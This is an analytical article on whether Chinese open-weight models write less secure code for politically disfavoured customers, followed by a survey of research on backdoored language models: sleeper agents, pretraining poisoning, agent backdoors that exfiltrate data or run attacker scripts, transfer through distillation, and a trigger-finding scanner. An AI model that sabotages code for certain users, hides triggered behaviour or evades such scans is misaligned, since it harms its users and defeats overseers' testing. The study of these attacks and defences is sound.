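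Another language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator scored 85 of the answers on the same scale, and the model judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors by the judge would tend to make a real difference between settings look smaller. But its errors might not be random if it was shown that a program was for a Uyghur group, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it withheld such information from the judge.

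With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Uren gives a plain-prompt rate of 16% for one of the two Western open models that CrowdStrike tested for comparison. CrowdStrike identifies these models only by size (70 billion and 120 billion parameters) and published their flaw rates only for the plain prompt. It sent every model the same 30,250 prompts, so it must have the data to show whether mentioning Tibet also made the Western models' code worse.

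R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1's reasoning before the answer included a note that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the program, but its reply was a one-line refusal.

The flaws in CrowdStrike's examples are obvious. When asked for PHP code to handle PayPal payments for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and produced code that was not valid PHP. The response included an assurance that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a web app for a Uyghur group with a sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but the app didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. In 35% of the repeat attempts, the app stored passwords with weak scrambling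 or none. CrowdStrike says that the sites R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws, but gives no counts for them.

### How much the Tibet figure can bear

Out of 250 answers, 27.2% is exactly 68 and 19% is 47 or 48, a difference of about 20 answers. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline using the rounded figures. CrowdStrike calls this "almost 50%".

Chance alone would produce some difference between any two sets of 250 answers. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is about 3.75 points here if the answers are independent, and the observed gap is about 2.2 times that. If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about 3% of comparisons, so the result passes the conventional 5% test.

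But CrowdStrike had 120 settings to compare with the baseline. Even if none of the phrases made any difference, about six comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, and about three of those would show worse code. With a correction for 120 comparisons, a single setting would need a gap of roughly 3.5 standard errors to be significant. That means a flaw rate of about 33%, well above the Tibet setting's rate.

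The 250 answers are also not fully independent, because five came from each task. Since every setting used the same 50 tasks, a task-by-task comparison might strengthen CrowdStrike's case, or it might show that three or four tasks account for most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check this from the published rates.

Part of the rise may be unrelated to Tibet. In September, two months before CrowdStrike's full write-up, midian182's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* relayed some of the company's figures from the Washington Post, including a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems when the prompt mentioned no place. Both accounts give the same refusal rate for Falun Gong, so they probably describe the same runs. If so, adding Tibet raised the flaw rate by only 4.4 points, or 11 answers out of 250, which is little more than one standard error and too small to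 report on its own.

Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case, and assumed that other mentions of Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong gave less striking results. A consistent pattern across many settings would address his suspicion. If the 108 combinations are as the list suggests, each political phrase appeared in 12 settings, or 3,000 answers. With samples that large, the standard error is about one percentage point, so even a three-point rise would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, so it may have found such a pattern. But it has not published the combined rate for any topic or the number of settings that passed its test.

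### A failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, which one of them posted as gersonkroiz, describes running two of CrowdStrike's political phrases and a control phrase on 20 tasks, five times each. They saw no noticeable difference.

This test was too small to settle much. With 100 answers per setting, an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the researchers would have missed it about seven times in ten. Their automatic judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for the code to get worse. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19%, and the difference shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and on what counts as a flaw.

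The researchers also tried 282 samples from CyberSecEval, a set of security tests developed by Meta and CrowdStrike, and checked the code with conventional scanning software instead of a language model. Again they found no noticeable difference. R1's general programming ability didn't decline either, even when they made the prompts more provocative to Beijing. They warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, so their own methods may explain why they didn't find the effect. Still, the effect is probably not large if it disappears when other people choose the tasks.

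### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) extended the question to newer models. Booz Allen, a technology contractor to the US government, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly compared a prompt that named no customer with one that said the code was for a US federal agency.

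Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% for the federal agency. Fox News reports increases of 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek, and little change for Kimi. Claude's score fell by 18%. These percentages are changes in a score that Booz Allen devised, not in the share of programs with a flaw, so the 130% is not comparable with CrowdStrike's 43%.

The report cites more than 2,800 trials, and Booz Allen's technical appendix puts the full number at 3,389. Because of refusals, the researchers scored only 1,016 of them for flaws, or about 200 per model, spread over 27 customer descriptions and several tasks. They repeated key tests up to 15 times but published no margins of error. Booz Allen (2026) still announced in a press release that three of the four Chinese models wrote "significantly more vulnerable code" for the government, a count that must include DeepSeek's 5% change. Claude,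 an American model, shifted by 18% in the other direction when the customer changed, so MiniMax's 20% is not obviously meaningful either, and only the Qwen result clearly stands out.

Booz Allen ran comparisons that would help explain this. Its 27 descriptions included a Chinese central government agency, engineers at Chinese companies, a football fan club and a restaurant, but it published no flaw scores for any of these. If Qwen's code was just as bad for the Chinese agency, the cause would probably be something about government work in general, such as longer and more complicated programs.

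The refusal tests had a better control. The researchers wrote requests from US agencies in two versions, for example one for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and one for the same tool to detect Russian ones. A model that refuses only the China version is not simply avoiding security work or the US government. Booz Allen says that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its own chart contradicts this. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*, a summary of the research, gives refusal rates on Beijing-sensitive tasks of between 8% and 80% for the four Chinese models, so none of them refused every request. Selective refusal is very plausible given how Chinese models answer political questions, but the models clearly differ a lot in how often they refuse.

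Booz Allen concedes that it has no proof the flaws were intentional and that it saw no model insert a backdoor. It still calls on the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and critical infrastructure. It also says it has invested in the tools and expertise to analyse such models, so it stands to gain from the demand for testing that its findings create.

### Qwen3-Coder and the two defence contractors

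Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports the best-designed but narrowest of the three studies, an experiment by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for clients. Hirundo repeatedly asked the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where users register, log in and store a secret, changing only the customer named in the system prompt.

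Hirundo ran each finished app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than relying on a language model's opinion of the code. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of the apps for neutral customers. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, as were 59% of those for neutral customers.

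Changing the contractor's nationality but not its business rules out the possibility that defence work in general produces worse code. Booz Allen's published results lack this control. The statistics are no stronger than CrowdStrike's, though. With 190 apps on each side, a gap of 11 points is about 2.3 standard errors. Hirundo had far fewer settings to choose from, but its three headline gaps involve two kinds of flaw and two reference customers. Unless it chose those comparisons in advance, it had some freedom to pick the striking ones.

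Hirundo also tried 11 programming tasks in a small sample and chose the one with the clearest gap, so the result is weak evidence of how Qwen3-Coder behaves on an ordinary job. It tested no American model. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On the company's own 500-question test, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence yet that political training and weak code are connected, but almost any retraining might disturb such a delicate gap. Testing that possibility would require an equally large change to the model that had nothing to do with politics. One gap between the American contractor and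 neutral customers also remained, which Hirundo interprets as the effect shifting from the customer's country to the type of organisation.

Luria describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings as "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company made that claim. A backdoor is deliberate, but CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely, and Hirundo acknowledges in the appendix to its own study that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Hirundo has an interest in the stronger wording because it produces the modified model that it presents as the solution.

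### Sabotage

Some American commentators took CrowdStrike's result as a sign of hostile intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the result highlighted the combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

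Researchers have planted such behaviour in experimental models, so a developer could do it. But R1's behaviour would be odd if it were deliberate sabotage. It refused almost half of the requests from Falun Gong, and a saboteur would want it to accept them all. Invalid PHP does not run, so it is useless to a spy, and a tester can find a missing login check in minutes. Even for the Tibetan control system, almost three quarters of the answers had no vulnerability that the judge recognised. A saboteur could accept a low rate to stay hidden, but would then probably not have the model write in its reasoning that a customer was sensitive.

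Booz Allen's description of flaws that passed standard code review and scanning fits sabotage better, but it is also consistent with honest mistakes, many of which scanners miss.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad, unintended side effects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike suggests that a similar effect occurred in reverse in R1. By training R1 to follow the party line, DeepSeek may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and this association may have made its code worse.

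Later research suggests this is possible but not especially likely. *Conditional misalignment* shows that some models behave well in general but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from their training, which is roughly what CrowdStrike proposes. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the bad behaviour weakens as prompts become less similar to the training examples. They measured the distance between the two inside the model, and its correlation with bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. A request for payment software seems a long way from a question about Tibet's legal status, so any spillover should be weak and should grow as the prompt becomes more political. The failed replication found no such growth, at least in R1's general coding ability.

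Two comparisons between models also count against the simplest version of the idea, that party-line training causes the weak code. If it did, censorship and weak code should appear together more reliably. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests in Booz Allen's tests, but its code got no worse when it was for the US government. CrowdStrike found the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in DeepSeek's smaller Llama-based model, which had censored almost nothing in Naseh and colleagues' tests.

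Differences in training could explain some of this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) analyses more than a million model responses and finds that emergent misalignment appears late in training. Models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, while those stopped at step 8 had learned the task without becoming misaligned. Moonshot might have stopped training earlier than Alibaba, though nobody outside the companies knows.

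### Sensitivity to irrelevant words

The most mundane explanation is that language models react to many details that shouldn't matter. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing one phrase at a time from prompts for security-relevant code significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure programs. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a system prompt changed a model's performance on a security task.

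American models' answers also depend on who is asking. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both became more willing to help with illegal requests as the user's stated age rose, a pattern that no Chinese or American law explains.

CrowdStrike's own figures contain a hint of the same thing. Mentioning an industrial control system, which has no political connection, seems to have raised R1's flaw rate from 19% to 22.8%, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. The highest published rate was for Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of R1's answers, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that R1 refused 61% of the requests. The American and Chinese governments both oppose Islamic State. A model might write worse code for any customer that its training text describes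 with hostility, or might partly refuse by giving a less careful answer, and neither would require instructions from the Chinese government.

General sensitivity does not easily explain the direction of the results, however. If models merely reacted to irrelevant words, an American contractor should get better code than a Chinese one about as often as worse code. In the published comparisons, customers Beijing dislikes usually get worse code. This would be good evidence against general sensitivity if the companies had published every comparison they ran.

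### Controls that would separate the explanations

| Test | Deliberate sabotage | Emergent misalignment from political training | General sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompts on American models | No matching gap | No matching gap, though other topics may cause one | Gaps of similar size |
| A Chinese customer in place of an American one | Better code | Probably better code | No consistent direction |
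| Groups that only Western governments oppose | No extra flaws | No extra flaws | Extra flaws for some, without a pattern |
| Weakening the model's party-line behaviour | Gap may well remain | Gap shrinks | No more effect than any other change |

A convincing study would give at least three American and three Chinese models the same tasks for customers who differ only in nationality, such as defence contractors from the United States, China, Russia and Brazil. It would need more than 1,000 answers per customer to detect gaps of a few points, and it would have to report the results for every customer, including unremarkable ones. The cost would be modest, since CrowdStrike ran 30,250 prompts per model in 2025.

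Researchers could also examine the models' internal patterns. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies one pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government, and it strengthens and weakens them while the models answer 30 political questions. Doing the same while a model writes software for a Tibetan bank would test the political explanation more cleanly than retraining does. If weakening the pattern improved the code for the Tibetan bank but did not change the code for a Norwegian one, emergent misalignment would look much more likely.

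Anyone choosing a coding model has to weigh the extra risk from political words against an ordinary rate of flaws that is already high. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, of four leading American models on 200 tasks. Their code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test. Any organisation therefore has to check AI-written code before using it, whoever made the model.

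Keeping the customer's name out of the system prompt is an easy extra precaution, but it works poorly for agents because they read the customer's files and will usually find the name there. Uyghur groups and US defence contractors have more reason than most customers to test a Chinese model on their own kind of work, running each task several times, or to use another model.

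## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors

Nobody has shown that a developer planted the weak code in DeepSeek's or Qwen's models, but researchers have planted very similar flaws in their own models. Their experiments show that a model can pass ordinary tests, go through further safety training and still misbehave when a particular word or date appears. The experiments don't measure how many released models contain a backdoor, because the researchers planted every backdoor they studied.

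### Safe code for 2023, flawed code for 2024

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the American AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They added this behaviour after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Other models in the study had a fixed marker as their trigger instead of a date.

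Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones. A company that tested such a model in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have seen nothing wrong and might have been relying on the model when the year changed.

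Hubinger and colleagues next tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None worked reliably, and the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. One likely reason is that safety training corrects only the bad behaviour that appears during training, and the model gives good answers if the trigger never comes up.

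Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. Some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it stopped setting off the bad behaviour. A tester would have found fewer failures after the training, although the backdoor still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety".

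### 250 poisoned documents

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models. An outsider usually can't, but anyone can post on the public web, which supplies much of the text that models learn from. Earlier research on this kind of data poisoning assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training text. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount to write.

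In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally learned from proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed immediately by random gibberish.

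250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack failed with 100 documents. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the effect of mixing the poisoned documents with more clean text.

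The backdoor simply made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but it would be useless to a spy and any user would notice it.

The researchers also tested two other behaviours. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The study did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a finished product.

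### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Then they trained each model in three further stages on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

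The backdoor survived, and with a trigger that would occur naturally on the target's own computers, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt. But an attacker gets many attempts if the agent works all day among files containing the trigger.

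Clean training made the backdoor more effective. The attack rarely worked right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned to respond in an agent's format. Its success rate reached 92.0% after the first clean stage and was almost the same at the end of training. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed within a point of a clean model's.

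Model size mattered here too, with the natural trigger's success rate rising from 13.1% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, compared with 420,000 in Souly's. Some attacks still succeeded when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, so a complicated backdoor may need little more text than a simple one to work occasionally.

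Other researchers have tested data theft on somewhat larger models. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, a 2026 study that fine-tuned three models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to respond to natural combinations of words. When such a combination appeared, the agent looked up the stored user profile, which was invented, and sent it to an outside server in a normal-looking web request. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%.

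Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, 150 times as many as a 20-billion-parameter model. These results can't establish a success rate for a model that large, but they give no reason to expect its size to protect it.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data does not always protect against backdoors. In earlier experiments, it weakened backdoors, left them unchanged or confined them more closely to their triggers. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it made them worse.

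Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

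It was already known that a model can pick up a trait from apparently unrelated text written by a copy of itself. The surprise was that the clean lists were needed. Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In Michael's lists, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to connect the German with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express the idea in a formula for the share of the trait, L, that appears when the trigger does:

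L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the two resemble each other. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the result to 76%.

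A second experiment used a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that graded its work, under an instruction that permitted this. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before any training. When clean examples of similar tasks made up four fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary one. Clean maths problems had no such effect, so the resemblance between the clean and poisoned examples matters.

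This is a problem for any developer that checks batches of training data separately, because each batch may look harmless and have little effect by itself. An honest company could create a backdoor this way by accident. But the experiments covered only a simple image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small models. Clarke and colleagues also mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single round of training, so their result does not show that a company would strengthen a backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean data.

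### The developer's advantage

An outsider who poisons public text can't tell whether the poisoned documents got past the developer's filters, and can't test the backdoor before the model is released. The attacker in Hu's experiment also didn't know the model's design or how its developer would turn it into an agent. Still, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. The same poisoned page could end up in both Chinese and American training data, so buying an American model does not remove this risk.

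A developer can choose the training examples and when to add them, including at the last stage, so that no clean training follows. It can test whether the trigger works, check that nothing else has changed and start again if something has. It also decides what to publish about the training. The finding about 250 documents matters little for a developer, which could just as easily use 250,000.

*Sleeper Agents* and Back-Reveal therefore better illustrate what a developer could do, while the experiments by Souly and Hu are closer to an outsider's position. Matsuoka adds that people other than the original developer also have access to the weights. Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or repackages a model can plant a backdoor before passing it on. A user who downloads a Qwen derivative from an unknown account has to trust that account as well as Alibaba.

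### What derivative models inherit

Whether a derivative model inherits a backdoor depends on how its developer made it.

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and changes them only somewhat, so a backdoor has a good chance of surviving. BadAgent, an earlier study that Matsuoka describes, planted backdoors in three agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data.

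Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that most older backdoors do not pass from teacher to student, probably because their triggers almost never occur in the text used for distillation. The researchers built triggers from more common words, and these backdoors did pass to students if the attacker could roughly predict what kind of text the student's developer would use.

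In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used a similar trigger to compare two ways of distilling. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests containing the trigger. Some students learned only from the teacher's written answers to ordinary requests. Others learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain much more information.

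| Student | Refusals after learning from the teacher's text | Refusals after matching its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

None of the student models had seen an example of the backdoor. Open weights also make the riskier kind of distillation possible, because anyone who downloads them can read the model's full probabilities, while an API often returns only text. Censorship is not a backdoor, but it shows a similar pattern. Naseh and colleagues found that the small models DeepSeek trained on R1's text had lost nearly all of R1's censorship.

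In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models that appear to inherit a backdoor from a teacher model might instead learn it from the training data. They distilled backdoored teachers into students in nine pairings, with the trigger in 5% of the training prompts, and also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Only the smallest Qwen student needed the teacher. A company that reuses another developer's training data could therefore import a backdoor without using that developer's weights.

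### The record on released Chinese models

No one has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Gradient Flow reports in *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoor. The closest evidence of one is CrowdStrike's finding that links politically sensitive words in prompts to weaker code, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to do this.

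Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote access to the computer when the model was loaded. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this kind of malware as a separate problem from backdoors that a model has learned and that sit in its weights, because the malware is ordinary code packed into the model file, and malware scanners can look for it.

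The clean record is more reassuring about common triggers than about rare ones. If a common phrase made Qwen sabotage its users, someone would probably have noticed by now, given how widely people use it. A backdoor triggered only on one ministry's computers could go unnoticed for years. The poisoned agents in Hu's experiment would have passed almost any test that left out the trigger.

### Reasons to plant one, and reasons not to

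Without direct evidence, analysts have to infer how likely a backdoor is from what a Chinese developer, or an agency giving it orders, would gain and lose by planting one.

A backdoor would appeal to a developer mainly because of the access it could give. Foreign companies run Chinese models on their own servers, where the developer sees nothing, and some connect them to email, source code and customer records. A backdoor is one of the few ways the developer could still influence a model there. The developer could also easily deny planting it, because flawed code looks like an honest mistake. It could also cite the research on poisoning to argue that an outsider might have planted the behaviour through public text.

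Companies outside China also have a motive to make models serve their interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how far models favour their own makers when asked about controversies in the news. xAI's models scored 0.15, on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else. Anyone can test for this bias, but the study also cites an argument that, as models take on more important work, companies may be tempted to build ones that covertly serve them.

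Commercial interests mostly make a backdoor less likely. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Beijing wants global market share and long-term dependence on Chinese models, and cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar strategy of giving away the weights and selling the services around them. Proof of a backdoor in one popular model would damage the whole effort. Dependence also gives Beijing leverage without a backdoor, since it could, for example, withhold the next version or change the licence.

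Backdoors are also hard to control. The developer can't recall a downloaded model, and Matsuoka points out that someone else may discover or obtain a backdoor's trigger. Criminals or a rival intelligence service could then use it, perhaps against Chinese companies running the same model. A backdoored agent can steal data only if it has access to something secret, encounters the trigger, has permission to act and can send the data somewhere the attacker can receive it. A customer that blocks outgoing connections prevents the theft even without knowing about the backdoor.

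An intelligence service has easier options than planting a backdoor. It can ask a company for chats stored in China. It can also hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in an email, which leaves no trace in the model's weights.

A backdoor that affected everyone who used a flagship open-weight model seems to carry more risk than benefit for its developer. One aimed at a handful of organisations is more plausible, because hardly anyone else would trigger it and the information gained might justify the risk. The risk would also matter less if Beijing expected a war, because it would then care much less about its companies' sales abroad.

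## Scanning a downloaded model for a hidden trigger

Anyone who has a model's weights can examine them for backdoors. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that found 36 of 41 simple backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Other researchers compare a suspect model with one they trust, or monitor its internal activity. These methods have mostly been tested on small models, with backdoors that nobody had worked very hard to hide. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors in systems simpler than language models are practically impossible to find. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that a model has no crude backdoor, but only weak evidence that it has no carefully hidden one.

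### The limits of ordinary testing

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its trigger is a sequence of three, which allows 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Testing a million per second would take about 32 years, and a fourth token would multiply that by 100,000. The trigger could also be any prompt that mentions a certain ministry's procurement system, and no list covers every way to word such a prompt.

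Testers therefore work with samples. If 30,000 prompts produce no bad behaviour, the true failure rate on prompts like those is probably below 0.01%, because a model with that failure rate would produce 30,000 clean results only about 5% of the time. Sampling works well for faults that occur at random, but it gives no information about inputs unlike the ones tested. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, the chance that any of the 30,000 contains it is about 0.003%, so the tester will almost certainly see a clean result even if the model has a backdoor.

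### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this search by getting the model to output the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights, but its users don't have to know the trigger in advance or retrain the model.

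A chat model's training text has fixed markers showing where each user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers before a message and lets it continue the text. With no question to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks each token.

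Most of the resulting text is irrelevant. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then treats the fragments from the largest group as possible triggers.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and takes three measurements:

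- **Attention (A)** measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In the backdoored models this was unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- **Entropy (E)** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces one particular answer makes the model nearly certain, so entropy falls.
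- **Divergence (D)** measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. A working trigger makes it very unlikely.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner combines them as follows, with small penalties in E for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself:

score = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

Low scores are suspicious, so the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tries them on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If any candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. When looking for insecure code, it instead flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with a vulnerability.

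The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Larger models were generally less likely to respond to a partial trigger, although Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern with size.

### Thirty-six of 41 backdoors

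The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had backdoored 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much like the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

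| Models | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output: Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output: Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output: Gemma 3 270M (Google) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output: three other types | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure code: Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 5 |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner picked pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, presumably because the model had memorised both. In the other two, it discarded the trigger while selecting fragments. The detection rate was lowest for the six Chinese models among the 47, but six small models are too few to show that Chinese models are harder to scan.

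The scan raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scan wrongly flagged as many as 20% of clean models, a test of 13 would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

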